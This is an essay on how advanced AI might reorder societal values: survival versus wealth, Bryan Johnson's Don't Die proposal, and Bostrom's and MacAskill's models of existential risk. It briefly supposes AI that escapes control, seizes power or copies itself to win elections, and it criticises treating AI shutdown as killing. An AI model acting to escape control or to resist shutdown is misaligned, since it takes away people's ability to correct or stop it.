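# How Advanced AI Might Change the Values a Society Should Put First

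## What it means to rank values, and what AI might change

A society cares about many things and sometimes cannot have all of them. Its *value ranking* is the order of importance people use to settle these conflicts. Some philosophers, entrepreneurs, religious leaders and AI researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence should change the ranking their societies now live by. They mean *transformative AI*, which changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and often *superintelligence*, which far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. They disagree about what should come first. The candidates include staying alive, the survival of the human species, the quality of its future, human dignity, technological progress, the AI minds that might succeed humanity, and a life of meaning or leisure.

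In an invented case, a government controls the release of an AI system that would cure nearly all disease and make everyone richer, but might also escape its makers' control and kill everyone. Its engineers put the chance of that at 5% if the government releases it today, 2% after five more years of safety work, and 1% after ten. While the government waits, people go on dying, at a rate that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts at 170,000 a day, or nearly 8 in every 1,000 people a year. The new wealth also arrives later, and liberty suffers because the government needs licences, inspections and some surveillance to hold rival laboratories back. But releasing the system at once would compromise people's dignity, because it would gamble with their lives without asking them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent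 AI*, give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the risk.

| | Release now | Wait five years | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system kills everyone | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Deaths from disease during the wait, per 1,000 people | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Expected deaths in all, per 1,000 people | 50 | 59 | 89 |
| Years of lost wealth and of controls on laboratories | 0 | 5 | 10 |
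| Has the public had a say? | No | Yes | Yes |

The third row adds the two dangers together. After a five-year wait, disease has killed 40 of every 1,000 people, and a 2% chance of losing the other 960 adds about 19 expected deaths.

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, define a value as a state of affairs that people believe to be good, so that they have to take it into account when they decide. Each value on its own puts the options in some order. Trouble starts when the orders differ, as they do for a politician in one of their examples, who wants both clean water and new jobs and has to rule on a chemical plant beside a forest. (The politician approves it, with expensive filters and a promise to replant.)

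Some values matter for their own sake, and others, such as money, matter only for what they bring. Philosophers call these *ultimate* and *instrumental* values, and they disagree about how many ultimate ones there are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), a utilitarian who thinks that only well-being ultimately matters will treat even friendship as instrumental. The same utilitarian may still advise people to reason with a longer list of values, because pursuing well-being directly often fails. So a slogan like "survival first" might be a claim about what ultimately matters, or only a good working rule.

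### Three ways to rank

*Lexical priority* takes its name from the dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. No amount of the lower value can make up for any loss of the higher one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), the philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping". A government that gives lexical priority to avoiding extinction, and has already waited ten years, would wait an eleventh to cut the risk from 1% to 0.99%, whatever the effect on wealth and liberty. Defenders can argue that survival has to come first because people need to be alive to have anything else, but this doesn't show that every small reduction in risk outweighs everything else. Nearly every public decision shifts some risk slightly, so under a strict lexical ranking the lower values would almost never affect a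 decision.

*Relative weights* let values trade against one another at set rates. Suppose the government counts 10 points against an option for each percentage point of catastrophe risk. Each year of waiting adds 4 points for deaths from disease, 2 for lost wealth and 1 for lost liberty, and a release without public consent adds 3 for dignity. (On this scale a death in the catastrophe weighs twice as much as a death from disease, since extinction also ends the future.) Releasing now then scores 50 + 3 = 53, waiting five years scores 20 + 35 = 55, and waiting ten scores 10 + 70 = 80. The lowest total wins, so the government releases the system today. Someone who thinks that only survival and dignity should count would drop wealth and liberty from the list. The five-year wait would then win with 40 points, against 50 for the ten-year wait and 53 for release today.

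A *threshold* ranking demands a minimum of one value and then lets the others decide. If the government refuses any risk above 2%, it can't release the system today. Both waits pass, and the government chooses the five-year wait because it is better for the sick, for wealth and for liberty. The longer wait would lower the risk further, to 1%, but this ranking gives no weight to reductions below the threshold. Griffin has a related idea, "discontinuity", one form of which holds that once people have enough of one value, any amount of another outranks more of the first. The weakness of a threshold ranking is that the choice of threshold needs a justification. A 2% limit excludes an option with a 2.1% risk even if it is far better in every other way. If the limit were 5%, all three options would pass, and the government could release the system today.

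Weighting values assumes a common scale on which a year of liberty and a point of extinction risk both have a number, and many philosophers doubt that such a scale exists. Joseph Raz's example, in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang argues that such options are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equal. If liberty and safety are like that, a score of 53 against 55 means very little. A large gap may still mean something, since people can often tell that one thing is better than another without being able to measure by how much.

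### Whose survival

"Survival" has two meanings in this debate. *Personal survival* is the continued life of people now alive, and *humanity's survival* is the continued existence of the species, whoever its members are. In the table above, someone who counts only deaths among people now alive would release the system today, because 50 expected deaths are fewer than 59 or 89, but someone who wants there to be humans in a thousand years would wait the full ten years.

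The conflict arises because a living person and the species face different dangers while they wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching an AI system against the danger that builds up during a delay. As Bostrom summarises the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly improvement in safety falls to the level of the yearly background danger. For a living person, the background danger is ordinary death, at about 0.8% a year in the invented case. Five years of safety work improve the odds by only 0.6 percentage points a year, so waiting is not worth it for that person. For the species, the background danger is only the chance that something else wipes humanity out first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, both the first five years of waiting and the next five are worth it. Binder concludes that selfish people who value their own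 survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, because such people will launch sooner if the gamble is safer.

Bostrom uses a simple model to show how much risk the personal view could justify. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Few people would take such a bet, and Bostrom goes on to richer models and does not base a policy on this one. In the forum discussion of *Optimal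 timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom declined to defend the claim that only existing people matter as the correct view all things considered, and proposed it as one part of a more complex view.

People who put their own survival first would not all choose the same timing, either. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait for better odds. A grandparent may prefer delay for a grandchild's sake. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65.

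### Prediction, adaptation and revision

Someone who says "AI will make survival the most important value" could mean three things. They could be making a *prediction* that people will come to value survival more. They could be describing an *adaptation*, in which people's ultimate values stay the same but new conditions change which priorities best serve them. Or they could be proposing a *revision*, on which survival was always worth more as an ultimate value than people thought. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson's Don't Die proposal, which would put staying alive above wealth and status, can be read in all three ways.

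Surveys and history can help predict which values people will hold, but even a correct prediction does not show which values they should hold. If people became more obsessed with social rank in an age of AI, that would not be a reason to admire rank.

Bostrom and colleagues give the clearest account of adaptation. They ask how each moral or political standpoint should shift, without arguing for any one of them. If a person now gives a goal emphasis *X*, then under certain special circumstances *Y* they should give it emphasis *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*), where *f* is a fairly simple rule that applies across many standpoints. In one example, a planner cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and a little about animal welfare. The planner allows factory farming while the country is poor but eventually discourages it as the country grows richer. The planner cares about animals exactly as much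 as before, but the country can better afford to act on that concern. In an extremely wealthy country, the exact degree of concern hardly matters, as long as it is above zero.

One value that people might revise is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which about seventy years fill a human life and further years add little. Bostrom argues that people drawn to this view have confused old age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, pain and loneliness. Without them, it is hard to see why the years should stop being worth having. Someone who held the full-cup view as a basic principle and gives it up has revised a value, while someone who only ever minded the frailty has merely adapted. Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This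 is good evidence that the old and ill want to go on living, but it has very little bearing on whether a person's two-hundredth year would be worth having.

Unlike a revision, an adaptation ends when the conditions behind it pass. So a government that puts safety first because AI is dangerous should give safety less priority once the danger is over.

### What AI is supposed to change

Most arguments for a new ranking rest on one or more of five expected changes. The first is plenty. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year, and more wealth might then matter less than it does now. The second is danger, which makes safety a higher priority because AI might destroy humanity or help people invent cheap weapons that could. The third is longer lives, which make death a greater loss because a person who dies might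 otherwise have lived for centuries.

AI may also change paid work, which gives many people their income, their standing and a good part of their sense of purpose. Bostrom and colleagues describe machines that could replace almost all human labour, except where buyers insist that a human do the work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects radically different jobs and much adjustment, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Finally, AI may create new kinds of minds, some of which might have interests. Such minds could copy themselves in large numbers. If each copy had a vote, the minds that copied themselves fastest would win elections, so a society that ranks equality highly would have to decide whom to treat as equals.

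Researchers disagree about how soon any of this will happen. AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and credits perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Largely on that evidence, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on 10 November, expects that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave later dates when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him that month in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil sees about a 20% chance that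 an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The forecasts differ mainly because Erdil doubts that automated researchers working with a fixed stock of computing power would set off a long chain of ever faster improvements. For humanity's survival, a slower path mostly means more time for safety work, but it is worse for personal survival, because about 800 million people would die between 2027 and 2040 at the present death rate.

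## The Don't Die proposal to put staying alive above wealth and status

Bryan Johnson made about $300 million when PayPal bought his payments company, Braintree, in 2013. He now spends about $2 million a year trying to slow his ageing, with dozens of pills a day, a last meal at 11 a.m. and frequent medical tests. The regimen made him famous, but he regards it as one part of Don't Die, his proposal for what everyone should value as AI advances. Johnson told Mills (2026), in *The Axios Show*, that society treats making money as the greatest trophy a person can win. He wants staying alive to take its place.

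He set out the argument in an interview with *WIRED* in July 2025. It has four steps:

1. AI is about to surpass human intelligence, and nobody can see what lies beyond that point.
2. No existing ideology tells people how to act in that position.
3. People disagree about almost everything else, but none of them wants to die right now.
4. So existence is the highest virtue, and wealth, status and power come after it.

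Johnson thinks people today understand their future about as well as *Homo erectus* understood antibiotics and smartphones, so the sensible course is to stay alive and find out what life can become. As he told Weiss in *How Not to Die in 2025*, "If you're dead, you can't ask questions." On this reasoning, people who disagree about other goals can still agree to put survival first, because they all want to live.

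In a podcast interview, Hampton's *Bryan Johnson’s Net Worth is $300M*, Johnson lists four commitments that go with the argument: not dying individually, not killing each other, not destroying the planet, and aligning AI with the same aim. (*Aligning* an AI system means making it reliably pursue the goals people intend for it.) The first depends mostly on daily habits, since Johnson thinks people slowly kill themselves with bad food and too little sleep and exercise.

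In *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn't Die*, a journalist from the longevity site Lifespan.io suggested that going to bed early may seem a feeble answer to superintelligence. Johnson replied that most people feel powerless over AI and the climate but can at least go to bed on time. He argued that people who start to look after their own bodies will then ask what their children eat at school, and will come to see politics and pollution differently too. His only evidence is his own experience, and plenty of people look after their health without becoming more interested in the planet.

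### From four rules to a movement

Johnson presented an early version of the proposal at a conference in July 2023. *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again* (Payton, 2023) lists its four rules: don't die, don't kill each other, don't destroy the planet, and "don't underestimate aligning with AI". Johnson added that nothing else mattered. The fourth rule seemed to mean that people should align themselves with AI, whereas under the later version they should align AI with human survival.

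On 7 March 2025 Bryan Johnson announced on X that he was building a religion, which he said would become history's fastest-growing ideology and save the human race. According to NDTV, he gave four reasons: superintelligence is arriving, no existing ideology solves AI alignment, the species might not survive, and individual death is no longer inevitable. That July he began looking for someone else to run Blueprint, his food and supplement company. In *Bryan Johnson is hiring a CEO for his company, Blueprint*, Pringle (2025) quotes him saying that the business kept him from his one consuming interest, how the human race survives superintelligence. By October 2026 he also had a company called Immortals, which charges members between $75,000 and $1 million a year for longevity care.

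In May 2026 doctors found that Johnson had autoimmune gastritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the stomach and which can lead to cancer. He made the diagnosis public on 30 June (AsiaOne, *Biohacker who wants to live forever reveals he has autoimmune disease*, 2026). His case is at an early stage, and although there is no cure, he has promised to try to find one (Landymore, *Bryan Johnson Spent Tens of Millions Trying Not to Die*, 2026). A month later he wondered on X whether he had taken "this whole longevity thing too far". The doubt seems to have passed. In October he said that AI might cure the disease if he lived another 30 years (Mills, *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*, 2026), and he asked *The Telegraph*, "Why do I need to defend that life is good?" (Cleave, *‘Biohacker’ Bryan Johnson*, 2026).

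Johnson's diagnosis bears on his claim that death is becoming optional, because he is one of the most closely measured people in the world and still developed an incurable disease before anyone noticed. It doesn't make it wrong to want to live. Johnson told Weiss that science already has the basic tools to slow ageing greatly and to regenerate organs, though clinics can't yet offer them as treatments. When Weiss asked whether he thought he was going to die, he said no, but on the Hampton podcast he said he was at peace with dying "in the most ironic way possible".

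### Acting without a forecast

Johnson still holds to the first step, that nobody can predict what happens after superintelligence. He told Mills that no human knows enough to say whether AI is leading to utopia, dystopia or extinction. Yet he also calls the spread of Don't Die inevitable and predicts what people in the 25th century will admire, which he couldn't know if the first step were true. His argument would work just as well with a weaker premise, that AI can make long-range plans unreliable without making the future entirely unpredictable. He likes to ask dinner guests what his son, a college student, should study, and none of them has a solid answer.

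When plans are unreliable, it makes sense to keep options open, and death closes off more of them than anything else. This is probably the best argument for Don't Die. But it makes survival a means to other goals, and a priority only until people can plan reliably again. Money also keeps options open. Someone who can't tell which jobs will exist in ten years has more reason to save, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify ranking wealth lower.

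The second step is harder to defend. Most religions and legal systems already forbid killing, and Johnson says that most religions offer a version of Don't Die. He mainly adds the commitment about AI, and his plans for it lack detail. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Technology Review jumps the shark*, complains that Johnson offers platitudes instead of a real plan. Johnson's most specific suggestion, from an *MIT Technology Review* interview quoted in BroBible's *Tech Multimillionaire Who Is Trying To Live Forever Is Starting His Own Religion*, is to give communities of AIs ways of resolving conflict that never end in the death of a human, an AI or the planet, but he doesn't explain how. Protecting the AIs could also be dangerous, because if switching one off counts as killing it, engineers could not shut down a system that threatened people.

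Johnson could answer that an ideology can be useful without solving the engineering problems. A society that agreed on survival as its first aim would presumably spend more on AI safety and accept longer delays, and its engineers would at least know what they were working for. This defence is reasonable, but people with many other outlooks would support the same policies, including anyone who opposes killing large numbers of people.

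### A wish that everyone shares

The proposal depends mostly on the third step. Johnson told the Lifespan.io journalist that survival is "the only thing we all agree upon", and he sees the world's response to COVID as evidence. Governments closed schools and businesses to save lives, but people fought over how long the closures should last, and many took risks to see dying relatives or to worship together. The pandemic is equally good evidence that people care a great deal about survival and that they will accept some risk of death for other things.

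Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but some people with a terminal illness ask their doctors to help them die sooner. Even if everyone wanted to stay alive, it might not be anyone's strongest wish. Suppose a mother puts her children first, a monk puts God first and a dissident puts freedom first, and all three put staying alive second. They share the aim of survival, but each would give it up for something else. If their society made survival its highest value, it would be following a ranking that none of its members holds.

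Johnson answers this by comparing Don't Die to democracy, a framework for people who disagree that does not claim to solve everything. He even told Hampton that no moral system is superior to any other. Democracy works without anyone thinking that voting is the most important thing in life, and an agreement not to kill one another could work the same way. But such an agreement doesn't make existence the highest virtue, because it sets a minimum that everyone can accept, much like a threshold ranking, and leaves people free to put wealth, God or their children first once they have met it.

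The argument also moves from not wanting to die now to not wanting to die at all. When Weiss asked how long he wanted to live, Johnson said that he was looking forward to Saturday and had plans for Sunday, and that living for tomorrow and living forever are identical concepts. If a person wakes up every morning wanting another day, they will never choose to die. But someone who wants to live until tomorrow may not want another day when tomorrow comes.

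### What makes death bad

A better case for the fourth step might start from why death is bad. In the essay *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things that more life would have brought. The dead don't suffer, but Nagel denies that a loss has to hurt. If a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant, something terrible has happened to that adult. Nagel also sees no natural age at which death stops being a loss. The fact that few people live much past ninety doesn't show that a ninety-year-old has nothing left to lose.

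Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) presents a similar idea as a story. A dragon, which stands for ageing, demands thousands of people to eat every day. The kingdom can't kill it, so it builds railways to deliver the victims efficiently, and its wise men say that being eaten is natural and even gives life meaning. Eventually engineers build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king regrets that they did not start years earlier, which could have saved millions of people. Bostrom argues that people accepted death when they could do nothing about it, and that the same acceptance leads to avoidable deaths once they can act.

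Both works support Johnson's view that death from old age is a great evil and worth enormous effort to prevent, but neither makes existence the highest value. Nagel holds that life matters chiefly for the experience it makes possible. He remarks that almost anyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling into a coma immediately, then dying twenty years later without waking up. The twenty extra years of existence are worth nothing to the person in the coma. Johnson comes close to agreeing. In a debate described in Futurism's *Call Me Johnson*, he said that many more people would want to live forever if society were not so brutal. If so, the worth of a long life depends on the conditions people live in, including, in large part, their wealth and liberty.

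Bernard Williams gives the best-known argument against living forever in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir and has been 42 years old for 300 years. She is bored with everything, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thinks an endless life would have to go wrong in one of two ways. If a person's character stays the same, everything that could happen to that sort of person will eventually have happened, and they will get bored. If their character keeps changing, they may have so little connection to who they will be in a thousand years that they have no reason to look forward to that life.

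Johnson expects great change and told Weiss that humans will soon be "unrecognizable from our current state". He is also training AI agents on his own personality and is open to continuing as one if his body fails, though he told Mills that he would much rather go on as he is. Williams would ask why either of these futures would count as Johnson surviving. One reply is that people already live through changes this large. A woman of fifty shares few aims with the girl she was at six, yet she is glad the girl survived. The philosopher John Martin Fischer, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), answers the objection that immortality would be boring by pointing to pleasures such as music, sex and good food, which people can enjoy repeatedly if they leave enough time in between. Elina could also stop when she had had enough, so her story gives people a reason to want a way out of a very long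 life, but not to die at eighty.

Williams's account of why people want to live is a stronger objection to Don't Die. People have some desires only on the assumption that they will be alive, such as the desire for dinner this evening. Others, which Williams calls *categorical desires*, give a person a reason to go on living, such as the desire to bring up a child or finish a book. These desires make death an evil for the person who has them. But Williams argues in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976) that someone can, without contradiction, be ready to die for the thing they live for. A father who runs into a burning house to save his daughter cares more about her than about his own survival. If existence were the highest virtue for each person, he would be making a mistake, and hardly anyone believes that.

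A defender could say that the father is following Don't Die, because the commitments cover other people's lives too. He risks his own life to save his daughter's, and she has more years ahead of her. This seems right, but it changes the proposal's aim to preventing deaths in general, and the argument for that aim can no longer rest on each person's wish to stay alive. The defense also doesn't cover the dissident who faces a firing squad for the sake of free elections and may not save a single life.

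### Whose life comes first

Applying Don't Die to everyone requires choosing between people now alive and the human species. Johnson usually speaks as if he were defending both. He told Fortune (2024) that his own mortality was irrelevant and that he wanted to make death optional for the people he loves. A year later his overriding concern was the human race, while in the *Futurism* debate it was "ending death". Protecting living people and protecting the species can require launching a powerful AI at different times, as they do in Binder's model.

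For example, the four commitments don't settle whether Johnson himself should support a ten-year pause in AI research. He is 49, has an incurable disease, and hopes that AI will cure it within 30 years. A pause might be good for humanity if it made AI safer, but it would use up a third of that time. The commitments start with the individual, but Johnson has also called the survival of the species the single thing he is consumed with.

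The most promising answer is that living longer and preventing extinction seldom conflict in practice. Johnson told Weiss that whether the species survives will be settled long before he would reach the end of a normal life, which would make extinction a greater threat to him than old age. People who hope to live for centuries also have a personal stake in what the world is like in 2300. This answer works well enough for the young and healthy, but not for the old and sick, who have less time to wait. To advise both groups, Don't Die would need a rule for how much extinction risk to accept in exchange for longer lives.

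### What happens to status

Johnson seems sincere about not putting money first. He told Hampton that he could have turned his fortune into about $10 billion by doing something boring, such as running a mortgage business, and that nobody in the 25th century would care. But he does want people in the 25th century to respect him. He ranks Don't Die with the printing press and the moon landing, and told Cleave that he belongs in the same lineage as Jesus, the Buddha and Muhammad. Wisdom of Crowds quotes his five levels of ambition, which run from starting a company to becoming god.

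This is an odd position for someone who wants status to matter less. Fame on that scale is a *positional good*, meaning its worth depends on having more of it than others. Johnson expects people to remember only two or three things from the century, so Don't Die can be one of them only if nearly everything else anyone did is forgotten.

Johnson can want admiration and still be right to rank staying alive above wealth and status. He can also say that respect in 500 years' time is very different from ordinary status, because he won't be there to enjoy it and can earn it only by leaving something that people still value. He describes the ambition as a form of gratitude for existing. The playwright Matthew Gasda (2026) fears that in a society that refuses to accept death, people will stop trying to pass anything on and the point of life will become "biological self-maintenance". Johnson's ambition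 counts against this, since he plainly wants to pass something on. But it also shows that even the most devoted follower of Don't Die wants something besides staying alive, and has spent much of his fortune on it.

His predictions about everyone else leave room for status too. He told Mills that the sources of prestige will change, and that in future it may come from being able to dunk a basketball at 49, which he is trying to do. Competing over sleep and fitness instead of working hours could still be an improvement, since it may leave people healthier and less tired. Johnson would like people to see sleeping under one's desk as stupid instead of impressive. Still, only one person can be the healthiest in the world, a title Johnson claims for himself, and the contest may favour the rich, who can afford a place at Immortals. But Johnson advises most people to sleep, eat well and exercise,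 and when Mills asked about the longevity treatments on social media, including his own, he admitted that most of them don't work. If he is right, the rich have less of an advantage than the price of membership suggests.

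## The survival of humanity or the quality of its future

Unlike Bryan Johnson's argument, the main arguments for putting humanity's survival first do not depend on each person's wish to stay alive. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that people have a duty to make sure humanity goes on existing, whatever they want. As Hou and Green (2023) explain in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Kant's ethics tells people how to act but assumes that people exist, whereas Jonas started from the axiom that humans must exist, because morality would vanish from the universe along with them. His own statement of the duty, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), requires more than bare existence. People should act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of "genuine human life". Keeping humans alive in captivity under the control of machines would presumably not fulfil this duty.

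In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom bases his argument on the number of people who could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, and the totals are far larger if people settle space or create digital minds. Derek Parfit had made a similar point in 1984 by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he saw a far greater difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because even a few survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

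Bostrom draws from this the rule *maxipok*, which says that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction would. In the invented case of the AI that cures disease, maxipok favours the ten-year wait because it has the lowest risk. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, though in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

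The argument from numbers works only if humanity would last a very long time once it got through the present dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to last only about six centuries, and preventing one catastrophe would mostly leave it exposed to the next. So Ord's first aim is *existential security*, in which the risk is low and stays low. He puts survival first partly as a matter of timing, since humanity would then reflect for a long time on what sort of future is best before trying to bring it about.

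Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill quotes in the forum discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, gives reasons to think security is attainable. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop epidemics, settlements in space could outlast a disaster on Earth, and AI systems could enforce treaties for billions of years. Even if the chance of reaching security is only 50%, the expected length of the future is still immense, at half what it would be with certainty. But several of these protections depend on AI that reliably does what people want, and the main uncertainty is whether anyone can build it.

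### What a precondition proves

Hou and Green argue for putting survival first without estimating how many people might live. They list five values that humanity needs in order to exist: survival, a next generation and an environment it can live in, society, education, and truth. They argue that if people valued the opposite of any of these, humans would die out and nobody would be left to value anything. Seeking extinction would therefore be absurd, because it would mean valuing the end of valuing. They conclude that "survival must precede flourishing", and that people should work out how to survive AI before asking which values would help them flourish with it.

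The charge of absurdity doesn't quite succeed. Suppose someone wants a world without suffering and believes that only extinction would bring it about. This goal is terrible but not self-contradictory, because a wish can come true after the person who had it dies, as people expect when they write wills.

A larger problem is that a necessary condition need not be the greatest value. A library needs a roof to keep rain off the books, and a librarian should mend a leak before buying more of them. But the roof isn't the most valuable thing in the library, and once it is sound, the librarian shouldn't spend the next ten years' budget making it slightly sounder. Hou and Green themselves say that each of the five values depends on the others, and that survival relies on truth. If being necessary were enough to make a value supreme, truth and education would be supreme as well, and the argument would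 give no way to resolve conflicts between them and survival.

The argument still gives anyone who hopes for anything from the future, whether justice or great music, a reason to fear extinction, and nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. When the danger is large and close, even a person who cares mainly about justice should often deal with it first. This is a threshold ranking, or an order in time like Ord's, and the case for it weakens as the risk falls. The argument also makes the value of survival depend on what people would go on to do.

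### Survival multiplied by quality

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, bases a rival case on that dependence. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that people who care about the long run should work on making good futures better as well as on avoiding catastrophe. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell for the series, sets out the underlying model, in which the value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*. *S* is the chance of reaching 2100 without an event that all but guarantees a future of almost no value. *F*, or flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such an event, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

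"Surviving" in this model differs from the survival of the human species. If an AI took control and kept some humans alive in an otherwise worthless world, that would count as failing to survive. If a pandemic killed every human but another species later evolved and built a civilisation, that could count as surviving. The model multiplies survival by quality, so if either is zero, the future has no value.

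Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as it could be. These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views.

| | Chance of survival | Quality if we survive | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | – |
| Remove all the risk | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Perfect the quality | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
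| Improve the quality a little | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Suppose humanity has a 20% risk of not surviving, and its future, if it does survive, would be 10% as good as it could be. Raising that quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk completely, and raising it to 100% would do 36 times as much good.

The ratio of the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) divided by *F*(1 − *S*), so raising the lower number brings the larger gain. With a 65% chance of survival and 50% quality the ratio is only 1.9, while with 99% and 1% it is 9,801. MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. But if quality is 10%, the two problems are equally large only when the chance of survival is also 10%, and at a 50% chance of survival the quality problem is still nine times as large. In the forum discussion, one reader argued that people who have studied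 AI alignment longest are the most worried, and another replied that worried people are more likely to choose that work. The conclusion depends at least as much on the 10% figure for quality as on *S*, and there is much less evidence for that figure.

Another objection is that surviving this century doesn't bring existential security, so humanity may be much further from safety than 80% suggests. MacAskill replied that danger in later centuries reduces the value of surviving this one and the value of improving the future by the same proportion. That is correct within the model, which assumes that nobody can affect the later danger, but Ord's ranking gives priority to reducing that danger.

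MacAskill and Trammell also argue that a world which needs saving is probably a bad one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with 19% quality and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with 1% quality and a 38% risk. Average quality is 10% and average risk is 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance (38 in 40) that they live in the badly run world. The expected quality of the future they save is then only 1.9%, so saving it is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average would suggest. A reader objected that competition between firms and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also produced much of human progress, so dangerous worlds might be unusually good. MacAskill was torn about how far this pattern would hold after advanced AI.

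### What people can actually improve

Since nobody can remove all the risk or perfect the future, it is more useful to compare smaller steps. On MacAskill's numbers, halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as raising quality from 10% to 11.25%, so the choice between them depends on which is easier.

Projects to help humanity survive are clearer than projects to improve the quality of its future. A single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for alignment research. Improving quality often means settling what rights digital minds should have or who may use the resources of other star systems, which requires laws and probably treaties. MacAskill regards this difference as the best objection to his view. He and Trammell guess that work on quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected,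 so the two roughly cancel out.

MacAskill and Trammell argue that the quality of the future is neglected compared with survival because most people badly want not to die. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone feels that strongly about whether people in a thousand years will make a subtle moral mistake. This argument is convincing, but as they admit, it also suggests that progress will be hard, since it is easier to warn people about a danger they already fear than to persuade them to care about something new. They reply that AI safety and pandemic prevention looked hopeless a decade ago, even to them, and have since become established fields. That is encouraging, but two successes are weak evidence of how often causes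 that look hopeless succeed.

People may also find it hard to tell which actions would help, because an action's lasting effects are not necessarily good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum critique, gives the example of a space treaty signed now, which might last for a very long time and still be worse than one that governments could write later with the help of superintelligence.

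### A scale for the quality of the future

The 10% figure relies on someone being able to score whole futures. MacAskill and Trammell set 100% at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution over how valuable the future might be. A person who comes to believe that much better futures are possible therefore has to lower the scores of all the others, even though those futures are no worse than before.

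MacAskill uses the term "common-sense utopia" for a world in which 100 billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, with no war and hardly any suffering. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that even such a world would miss almost all of the value the future could hold. If so, the low score for quality is reasonable. But if such a world deserves 90%, and humanity will probably reach it if it survives, the comparison reverses. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 90%, removing the risk to survival gains 0.18, while perfecting quality gains only 0.08.

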